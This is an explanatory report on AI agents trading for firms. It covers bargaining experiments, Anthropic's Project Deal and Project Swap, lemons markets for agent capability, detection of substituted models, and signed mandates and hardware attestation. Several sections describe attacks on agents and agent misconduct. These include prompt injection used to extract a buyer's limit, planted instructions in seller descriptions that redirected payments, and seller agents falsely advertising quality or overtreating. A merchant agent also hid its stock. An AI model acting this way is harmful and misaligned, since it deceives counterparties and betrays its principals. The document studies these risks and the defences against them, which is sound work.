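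Claude Sonnet 5 also made extractive counteroffers, but exact values improved its proposals so much that both agents gained more. With coarse information, it had missed over a quarter of the possible gains, while GPT-6 Sol had missed only about 2%. This suggests that disclosure helps when a good deal is hard to find, but hurts when the agents could have found one anyway.

A version of the experiment with ten goods instead of two supports this. Exact values raised the realised gains for nine of the ten models and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%, although exact values had worsened its results with two goods. Commercial contracts often cover delivery dates, quantities and warranties as well as price, so they may be closer to the ten-good version than to bargaining over price alone.

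Conversation also helped agents find value. When agents had the least information, raising the message limit from two to twelve increased GPT-5.1's gains in the resource trade by 30.6 percentage points. With full information, the increase was only 2.8 points. This comparison covered only six markets, but it fits Crawford and Sobel's result, because agents trading several goods both benefit from saying which ones they want.

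In the bargaining setting, where the price only divides a fixed total, Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation at 1 if the two sides shared the gains equally, less if they shared them unequally, and 0 if they reached no deal. In the example order, a price of 85 would score 1, 95 would score 0.56 and 99 would score 0.13.

With six messages, full disclosure improved the average score for seven of the ten models. For Grok 4.7, it raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 80% to 100%, but the average score of the deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Most of the gains went to whichever agent made the first offer. Sellers running on Grok 4.7 got 98.7% of the gains when they moved first and 17.4% when the buyer did. In the example order, those shares correspond to prices of about 99.6 and 75.2. More messages gave the other agent time to resist. When the number of messages increased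 from two to six, the average score of deals made by fully informed Claude Opus 5.5 agents rose from 0.24 to 0.92.

Firms also have little reason to disclose first. In a smaller set of auctions with four models, revealing exact values only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and revealing them only to the buyers lowered it.

The agents' mistakes complicate the results. In 13 of the 180 bargaining negotiations without full information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have lost it money, and in 11 of those it had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer. The researchers' software blocked all 13 deals. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, so agents that think for longer may find more value or claim it more aggressively.

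### A mediator that knows both sides' values

If exact values help agents find deals but also lead them to demand too much, a mediator could receive the values instead. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in 30 resource trades. A third copy of the model, instructed to maximise the total gains, proposed one exchange, which each negotiating agent privately accepted or rejected.

When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the agents achieved nearly the maximum possible gains. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. A poorly informed mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it had to guess what the agents wanted, whereas agents negotiating directly could learn this from each other. The mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so the comparison cannot show how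 much of the improvement came from moving the information to the mediator.

The researchers gave the mediator true values, but a marketplace operator would have to ask the firms for theirs. Suppose the operator sets the price halfway between the two reported limits. If both firms in the example order are honest, the price is 85. A buyer that reports 80 instead of 100 lowers the price to 75 and gains 25 instead of 15. The supplier has the same incentive to exaggerate its cost. If it reports 90 while the buyer reports 80, the mediator concludes that no deal is possible. Mediated trades are therefore subject to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem too, unless the mediator can verify the limits. The firms would also need proof that the mediator kept their limits secret and followed its announced pricing rule.

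### When one side has the better agent

So far, both firms have had equally capable agents, but in practice one side may have a stronger model. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. The agents then posted items and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

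Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market alongside the real one. In the real market and one simulation, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two simulations, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

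Anthropic compared sales of the same items across all four markets and estimated that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more per item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the average price of about $20. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because part of its advantage could come from picking better opportunities.

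The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models' deals, rating Opus's 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). They rated the deals after seeing the results of all four markets, but without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be due to chance.

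Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on the sale price, once Anthropic had allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. If this holds in other markets, a firm cannot make up for a weak model by writing tougher instructions.

A stronger agent might also get its opponent to reveal private information. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, and her colleagues ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including talks over employment and rental contracts. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes one negotiation in which an agent tried to get such information through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them. If that works on a buyer's agent, the supplier learns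 the buyer's limit without disclosing anything in return.

Vaccaro suggests that capable agents could reduce inequality by giving professional negotiating skill to people who have no time to learn it and cannot afford to hire a negotiator. But agents could also increase inequality if the people with the most resources have the strongest ones.

### How well agents know their own principals

An agent can also miss a good deal because it knows too little about the person it represents. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment published in September, measured this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy.

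Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent guessed. The two rankings put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. Disclosure between agents wouldn't fix this, because an agent can't disclose a preference that its participant never mentioned.

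Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

Every agent in Project Deal and Project Swap was a Claude model, and every principal worked for Anthropic. The cooperative agents' generosity may therefore come from how one developer trains its models. This generosity did little harm among colleagues swapping books, but a supplier would soon replace an agent that accepted a worse price to please the buyer. Agents from different developers may also be less considerate towards each other.

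Anthropic is studying how its agents should treat counterparties whose goals conflict with their users'. According to 凤凰网, the company has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while reaching fair outcomes. It is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of the other party's agent and how often it should check with its user. Anthropic can train its own models to follow such norms, but a firm that deploys one will often face an agent whose developer chose different norms or none.

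## Claims about quality and conduct that cannot be checked

A firm that hires another company's agent to review a contract may not know how good the review is until it has paid, and perhaps not even then. The provider may know more than the buyer about how reliable its agent is before the deal (hidden information), and may do less work than it promised afterwards (hidden action).

### The market for lemons

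In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that hidden quality can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. His example was the used-car market, where buyers may discover a car's faults only after the sale, but the argument applies to any product whose quality only the seller knows.

Suppose a reliable agent's work is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to provide, while an unreliable agent's work is worth 40 and costs 20. Either trade creates a gain of 20, so if buyers could tell the agents apart, both kinds would sell, at different prices. If they can't, and half the agents are reliable, the work is worth 70 on average, so a buyer will offer at most 70. That doesn't cover the 80 that reliable work costs, so the reliable providers leave. Buyers then know that only unreliable agents remain, and offer at most 40.

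If a share *s* of the agents is reliable, a buyer will offer at most 40 + 60*s*.

| Share of reliable agents | Most a buyer will offer | Do reliable agents stay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | No |
| 60% | 76 | No |
| 66.7% | 80 | Just |
| 80% | 88 | Yes |

Trade in reliable agents therefore survives only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market. Even then, the trade is fragile if providers can choose their quality. When 80% of agents are reliable and the price is 88, a reliable provider earns 8 per job and an unreliable one earns 68. A provider that switches to a worse agent gains 60 per job, because buyers don't notice and the price stays the same. Once enough providers have switched, the reliable share falls below two-thirds and the remaining reliable providers leave. Lowering quality is easier here than in a used-car market, because a company that sells an agent's work can rent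 a cheaper model the same day.

### Agents that advertise their own abilities

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies Akerlof's argument to agents that find each other through public directories. An Agent Card in the A2A protocol lists an agent's skills but has no field for its success rate, the evidence for its claims or when to check them again. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same card. In Mittal's example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the clauses in a contract that set out which party must compensate the other. The summary is fluent, well organised and wrong, and the planning agent receives no error message.

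Unreliable providers can make such claims as easily as reliable ones, so buyers learn nothing from them. Mittal proves that no provider then gains by paying to become reliable. Overclaiming stops only if passing the buyers' checks would cost an unreliable provider more than it would gain by looking reliable. In the example above, looking reliable could raise the price from 40 to 100, so passing would have to cost an unreliable provider more than 60. One possible check is a task whose answer the buyer already knows.

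A small simulation illustrates the proof. Reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, and half the providers initially pay to be reliable. Without checks, almost none pay after a few rounds. With checks that cost an overclaimer 1.5 times what it would gain, 58% of providers pay. Mittal chose both success rates and queried no language model, so the simulation is not evidence about real markets.

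An agent can also overstate its ability without intending to deceive, because its model's estimate of that ability is wrong. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models seemed less overconfident, but there was no trend among GPT or Llama models. Agents also misjudge work they have already finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated a 77% success rate on tasks where the real rate was 22%.

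Mittal's proof assumes that each provider knows how reliable its agent is, so it doesn't fully cover providers that overclaim sincerely. The threat of a penalty can deter a provider that is lying, but not one that believes its own claim. A provider can test its agent to find out, but it has a reason not to when nobody verifies claims. A provider that measures a success rate of 55% must either publish a poor figure or lie, while one that never measures can sincerely advertise its agent as reliable. Taking the majority answer from several agents is also less useful than it seems, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

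Agents also overclaim deliberately. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, played every buyer and seller. Sellers chose each product's true and advertised quality separately, and the advertised quality alone set the price. When buyers' ratings were the only check on them, sellers advertised poor goods as good ones. They did so less when the market also offered a guarantee backed by a deposit that a dishonest seller would lose. Buyers couldn't respond to the cheating by offering less than the set price, so the simulation shows the dishonesty Akerlof described but not the resulting market collapse.

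### When the buyer cannot see the work

Some sellers, such as garages and dentists, both diagnose a problem and sell the solution. A customer whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new part, or even whether the garage fitted one. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested how GPT-5.1 agents behave in such a market.

Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market received 1.6. Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving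 the cheap one.

In theory, selfish sellers always give the cheap treatment but charge their higher price, which competition pushes down to 3. A buyer then gains 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average and a seller earns 1 per buyer, so buyers and sellers together gain 12. If a liability rule forces sellers to solve the problem, the total doubles to 24.

When the agents met only once, most markets broke down because buyers stayed out. The exceptions were markets with the liability rule and those whose sellers were instructed to maximise everyone's combined gains. Over 16 rounds, lower prices brought buyers back, but sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds affected sellers' honesty only slightly and inconsistently.

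The buyers' agents looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. If buyers can see which treatment they receive, a seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. A seller that charges 3 and 9 makes 1 on the cheap treatment and 3 on the expensive one, so a careful buyer should expect to get the expensive treatment whether or not the buyer needs it.

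For a company that sells AI work, a cheaper model is the equivalent of the cheap treatment. Suppose a provider charges 90 for reliable work that costs it 80. If it secretly gives one job in ten to the unreliable agent, its average cost falls from 80 to 74 and its profit per job rises from 10 to 16. The buyer's average gain falls from 10 to 4, but nine of every ten jobs the buyer checks will be as good as promised.

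### Detecting a substituted model

Some resellers of access to AI models already seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. Many researchers use unofficial resellers because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their countries. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and they tested three popular ones. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those typical of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions in a medical test correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint test can support a suspicion of substitution but cannot prove it.

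It is harder to catch a provider that substitutes only some of its answers. The method of Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, needs only the text that the provider returns:

1. The auditor sends, for example, 200 ordinary requests to the provider.
2. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the auditor adjusts for this overall shift.
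4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain, which in these tests meant more than five to eight out of 200.

The table shows how often the method detected substitution when the provider advertised the model Qwen3.8-27B and gave long answers to 200 requests.

| Model secretly used | For 5% of requests | For 10% | For 25% |
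|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. But the method almost always missed the previous release when the developer itself ran it, even with 400 requests. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it cannot check a provider that claims to use one of the leading closed models.

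Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, identify a model by the tools it chooses rather than the text it writes. For example, they ask it to schedule a meeting and offer several calendar tools that do the same thing. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and 1,000 questions were enough to tell apart every pair among 36 models. The method is also less affected by the hidden instructions that many providers add to a customer's request. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions without changing the model, two earlier text-based tests wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of 15 trials, compared with one for their test.

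These errors matter because a failed test can damage an honest company. Suppose 100 providers all add hidden instructions, and 10 of them also substitute models. If a test detects all 10 but wrongly flags 7% of the other 90, about 6 of the 16 flagged providers are falsely accused. If it wrongly flags 67% of the other 90, about 60 of the 70 flagged providers are falsely accused.

A provider can still evade the tool test by mixing in enough genuine answers from the advertised model. One that advertised GPT-4o passed when half its answers came from that model and the rest from its smaller version. For GPT-5.4, 40% genuine answers were enough. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison, such as the developer's own service.

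A buyer in a marketplace usually has less information and access than these auditors. The supplier may never have said which model its agent uses, and may stop replying to a buyer that asks 1,000 questions about calendars. Even a supplier that uses the promised model could instruct it to read only the first ten pages of every contract, and none of these tests would detect that.

### Agents that do not check

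Agents may also fail to check claims that they could check. Researchers at the software company Salesforce studied this in more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). Each agent worked for a different principal in an isolated computing environment with its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and the tasks ranged from legal work to contract negotiations.

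Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a document or other source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted what others told them about files, access and events. The researchers conclude that, without checks built into the rules, a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member.

Some agents noticed a contradiction and still failed to protect their principals. In one scenario, a shopper's agent needed eight tents by a certain date. The merchant's agent said only two were available and more would take 18 days to arrive, although its warehouse held 40. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping list showed a carton of the same tents about to leave that warehouse. The merchant's agent refused to give stock figures, and the shopper's agent gave up, although it could have placed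 an order that met all its requirements.

In another scenario, a platform's agent had to decide who should get $428 after a disputed delivery. It didn't pay the seller, because the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers. But it accepted the seller's false statement that the parcel's postcode matched the order, so it kept the money on hold when it should have refunded the buyer.

The study shows which failures occur but not how common they are. Automated tools did much of the sorting. The researchers mostly tested each model with its own developer's software, so they could not separate the model's effects from the software's. The principals shared a goal in 374 of the 488 scenarios. Trusting a colleague's agent is often reasonable, so the lack of checking is most worrying in the 58 scenarios where the principals' interests were opposed.

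### Why one score for the outcome hides these failures

Developers usually test agents by scoring the result of a task. In one of Salesforce's runs, an agent had to report the outcome of a recent event that it couldn't look up. It relied on what other agents said they had read, opened none of their sources, and received full marks because the answer was right. If the other agents had been wrong or dishonest, it would have behaved the same way and failed.

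A single score also misses harm to one principal when the overall result looks acceptable. In a dispute over a service failure, a client's agent and a vendor's agent agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks. A separate review of the messages gave the vendor's agent only 4 out of 10 because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. Similarly, of 175 valid contracts that agents negotiated, 73 matched on both sides but missed gains that the two firms could have shared.

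A false claim that raises the price in the example order leaves the two sides' combined gain at 30, so the total can completely hide a successful lie. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each agent separately, against its own principal's instructions and the rules of the market. This requires records of what every agent knew and did. The researchers had these records in their laboratory, but firms in a real marketplace usually don't.

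### First offers and manipulation

Sellers can also influence a buyer's agent through the timing and wording of their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market that Microsoft built, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customers asked for particular dishes and amenities from restaurants, or services from contractors. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The study is from October 2025, so its results for individual models are out of date.

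When agents were given the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, customers did worse if the search returned more businesses. In the largest restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

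All the models strongly favoured the offer that arrived first, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The advantage was sometimes smaller. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. If buyers' agents behave like this, a supplier may gain more by answering a second sooner than by improving its product. These figures show how often each offer won, but not how much cheaper a late offer would have to be to beat an early one.

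Newer research measures a cue's influence as a price. If an agent is as willing to buy a product at 105 with a "bestseller" label as at 100 without one, the label is worth 5 to the seller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies this measure to several models and finds that they respond to some marketing cues and not others, in a pattern that doesn't simply copy human behaviour. It also finds a strong bias towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026), which studies how agents book services, treats the first-offer effect as a test that a model must pass before its preferences can be measured. Both study individual choices rather than a whole market, so they can't confirm that the 10- to 30-fold advantage still holds.

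Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, although strongly worded planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business.

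Planted instructions work because a language model receives its user's instructions and a seller's product description as text in the same input. It can be trained to treat the seller's text only as information, but that training sometimes fails, and the agent then follows instructions that a person would know the seller had no authority to give. A firm can limit the damage with controls outside the model, such as a spending cap that separate software enforces, but the agent can still choose the wrong supplier within that cap.

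### Would more capable or more suspicious agents help?

More capable agents would avoid some of these failures. In Microsoft's market, the stronger models generally resisted manipulation better. But the improvement was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic, yet in some tests it accepted the first offer every time. The models in Salesforce's study were much newer and still didn't check each other's claims.

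Better reasoning also can't replace missing information. In the lemons example, the buyer reasons perfectly and still offers only 70, because it has no information that distinguishes a reliable agent from an unreliable one. Suppliers will use better models too, which may make their false claims more consistent and harder to catch.

A firm could instead instruct its agent to be suspicious. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* offers some evidence that this improves judgement, since the agents it tested tended to estimate their success most accurately when told to look for bugs in the finished work. Those agents could inspect the work they were reviewing, though, and a buyer's agent often can't inspect the supplier's work.

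Where checks are possible, they cost money. Suppose a test that costs 10 always reveals whether an agent is reliable. Buyers could then pay each provider a price that reflects its reliability, and the reliable ones would return to the market. But each trade creates a gain of only 20, so the test would use up half of it. If the test cost more than 20, the firms would do better not to trade.

An agent that refuses every doubtful deal also loses good ones. The trusting agent in the earlier example, which gains 20 from an honest supplier and loses 40 on a substitute, gains on average if the chance of cheating is below one-third. At a 10% chance, an agent that refuses such deals gives up an average gain of 14 per refusal. In Erlei and Meub's market, if every buyer stayed out, the total would be 6.4, about half of what theory predicts when sellers cheat as much as they can. Staying out may still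 have been sensible at the prices sellers first asked, since lower prices later brought the buyers back.

Sellers can also exploit an agent's caution to take business from their rivals. One of the manipulative descriptions in Microsoft's market falsely claimed that nearby restaurants had contaminated food. An agent that takes every warning seriously would avoid the honest restaurants and order from the one that lied. To tell a real warning from a false one, the agent needs evidence from someone other than the competing sellers.

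## Proving who an agent acts for and what it ran

A firm can get some of this evidence from cryptography and specialised hardware, without inspecting its counterparty's agent. Each technique proves one narrow claim, and most of them require the firm to trust someone.

| Proposition | Technique | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| This agent may buy these goods for this principal | Signed agent descriptions and mandates | Whoever vouches for the signing keys |
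| One fact is true, such as sufficient funds | Selective disclosure, zero-knowledge proof | Whoever certified the fact |
| This software ran | Remote attestation | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine |
| This model produced this answer | Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Nobody, but the proof takes a long time |
| Neither side's secrets left the negotiation | Confidential room | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine |

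### One purchase through three protocols

Three protocols use digital signatures to establish identity or authority. A2A lets an agent's operator sign its Agent Card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise agents that Visa has approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, proves what an agent's principal has authorised it to buy. In each case, the signer uses a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the signed text has changed.

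Suppose the buyer in the example order lets its agent spend up to 100 without supervision, and the two agents settle on 85. A purchase that used all three protocols would run as follows:

1. The buyer's agent drafts two open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase that it hasn't yet found. The checkout mandate lists acceptable goods and suppliers, and the payment mandate sets the maximum of 100. A purchasing manager reads and approves both on a screen that no language model controls. Her signature covers the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the mandates.
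2. The agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card and checks its signature.
3. The agent signs its requests to the supplier's website, and the supplier checks that Visa has registered the agent.
4. The agents agree on 85, and the supplier signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
5. The buyer's agent completes and signs closed versions of both mandates. They include a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character.
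6. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the buyer's card details. That company checks that 85 is within the maximum and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks the goods and its own name against the buyer's conditions.
8. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the supplier both return signed receipts.

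If the manager is available at the end, she can approve the finished checkout herself, and the open mandates are unnecessary. The supplier can also require her approval if it cannot tell whether an order meets her conditions.

### What the signatures establish

A signed Agent Card protects the buyer from shadowing, an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so that the buyer's agent sends its work to an impostor. To check a card, the buyer's software puts the text into a standard form, fetches the signer's public key and verifies the signature. Ghumare stresses that this shows only that the card is intact. An impostor can sign its own card, so the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key, and A2A has no standard registry in which to look it up. A signer can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions, which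 may influence the buyer's agent when it reads them.

Shops used to recognise software visitors by their network address and the name they gave, both of which are easy to fake. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* asks shops to check a signature on each request instead. Cloudflare handles web traffic for many shops and checks the signatures for them, as its employees Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*. An agent's developer registers it with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. Every request carries a start and end time, a random string that the agent uses only once, and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the key, checks the times and the tag, rejects any random string it has recently seen, and verifies the signature. Rejecting reused strings stops a thief from resending a copy of a valid request.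 Mastercard's Agent Pay works much the same way.

Card networks have begun to use these systems. Birch reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents across Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants. He says registration with a card network identifies the agent to a merchant, but does not give the merchant portable, legally recognised proof of the principal's identity. If the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is, in his words, "a well-signed statement about nobody". Birch thinks Europe's legal framework for electronic identity and signatures could provide this proof. The buyer's agent must also find out whether the supplier is a real business and whether the bank account belongs to the supplier.

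AP2 comes closest to proving authority. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires predictable software to carry out every check, even where a language model does everything else. The accompanying guide, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates stop a manipulated agent from spending more than 100 or buying from a supplier that isn't on the list. But if the supplier's agent persuades it to pay 99 instead of 85, the payment still passes every check and the buyer loses 14.

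The supplier must also trust whoever vouches for the manager's approval. AP2 offers two models. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the manager a credential that she can use with many agents. In the other, the agent's provider signs the mandates with its own key after she consents. The second model is simpler, but it relies on a company that may earn a commission on the sale, and the supplier has to decide separately whether to trust each provider.

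A mandate proves what the principal approved at the time of signing. In the earlier example, a principal lowered its procurement agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. A signed mandate could make matters worse there, because the agent would hold valid proof of the old limit. AP2 recommends letting mandates expire as soon as the task allows and giving users a way to manage the active ones. The supplier would still have good reason to accept an unexpired mandate for $20,000.

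### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

The checkout mandate might list ten approved suppliers, and the buyer does not want to tell any of them about the other nine. AP2 uses selective disclosure to keep the other names hidden. When the manager approves the list, the software replaces each name with a hash of the name and a random string, then signs the list of hashes. The agent later gives a supplier that supplier's name and the matching random string. The supplier computes the hash and finds it on the signed list, but learns nothing about the other names. Without the random strings, the supplier could hash the names of all its rivals and look for matches. The software can also add fake hashes to hide how many suppliers the buyer approved. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, applies the same technique to Agent Cards, so that an agent could reveal different parts of its description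 to different counterparties.

AP2 also normally hides the buyer's price limit from the supplier. The maximum of 100 is in the payment mandate, which goes to the card company and the payment processor, while the supplier receives the checkout mandate. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, and a large supplier may process its own payments. It would then see the maximum when checking the payment. The price of 85 is final by then, so the buyer loses nothing on this order, but the supplier can ask for 99 on the next one.

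A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. Selective disclosure cannot do this, because it either reveals a whole value or hides it. Suppose the supplier wants to know that the buyer can pay 85. The buyer's bank signs a commitment to the balance, which is a scrambled value that hides the balance and prevents the buyer from changing it later. The buyer then proves that the balance minus 85 equals a sum of powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), with each power used at most once. No negative number can be written this way, so the balance must be at least 85. The proof reveals neither the balance nor which powers the buyer used. The same method could prove that a price is within a mandate's limit.

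The buyer should not let the supplier choose the threshold repeatedly, because a supplier that keeps asking whether the balance is at least a different amount can halve the range with each answer. It could find a balance between 0 and 1,000 in ten questions. The proof also depends on the bank's information, which will be out of date if the buyer spends the money after the bank signs.

A buyer can easily prove that it has sufficient funds because a bank can certify them, but nobody can certify the most it would be willing to pay. A supplier may have invoices that prove its cost of 70, but in a negotiation it would usually rather keep them secret, because a buyer who saw them could offer 71.

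### Which software ran

A firm can use remote attestation to prove what its agent is running. Some processors from Intel and AMD, and some of Nvidia's graphics chips, can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. If the supplier runs its agent in such an area, the check has four steps:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
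2. The buyer sends a new random string, so that the supplier cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random string with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The buyer checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the random string, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The buyer needs to know which measurement to expect. The measurement is a hash, which doesn't show what the program does, so either the supplier publishes the software or an auditor that both firms trust examines it and vouches for the hash. An auditor would let the supplier keep its prompt secret and still prove, for example, that the prompt contains no instruction to lie about quality. But changing a single word of the prompt changes the measurement, so the supplier needs a new audit every time it edits the prompt.

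The measurement also covers only what the supplier's software loads into the protected area and includes in the hash. If the agent reads its price limit from an outside database, the measurement doesn't include the limit. It also doesn't include the model if the supplier rents one from OpenAI or Anthropic, because that model runs on the model developer's servers. The model developer would have to supply its own attestation. Nearly all of the widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on a few such developers.

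Even with a perfect attestation, the supplier might run an honest agent in the protected area and let a different one answer the buyer's messages. To prevent this, the protected software creates an encryption key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. If the buyer encrypts its messages with that key, only the attested software can read them. This would prove that the agent in the deal is the one the buyer examined, which the scheme in which firms run copies of each other's agents needed but lacked.

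### Attacks on the hardware

Three physical attacks published in autumn 2025 undermined this kind of evidence. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between a computer's processor and its memory. Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built such a board for about $50 for their attack, Battering RAM. The board redirects the processor to memory the attacker controls, which broke the protection of Intel's and AMD's chips on machines with the older DDR4 memory.

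WireTap, an attack developed by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, instead only records the traffic between a chip and its memory. Intel's chips encrypt what they store in memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By recording this traffic while the chip signed an attestation, the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the secret signing key. A few weeks later, the TEE.fail attack extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to AMD's chips, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The TEE.fail researchers also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics chips.

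Anyone who has such a key can sign a measurement of any software while running something else. A buyer that receives a valid signature then knows only that the key came from a genuine processor. Manufacturers can cancel a stolen key only after they learn of the theft.

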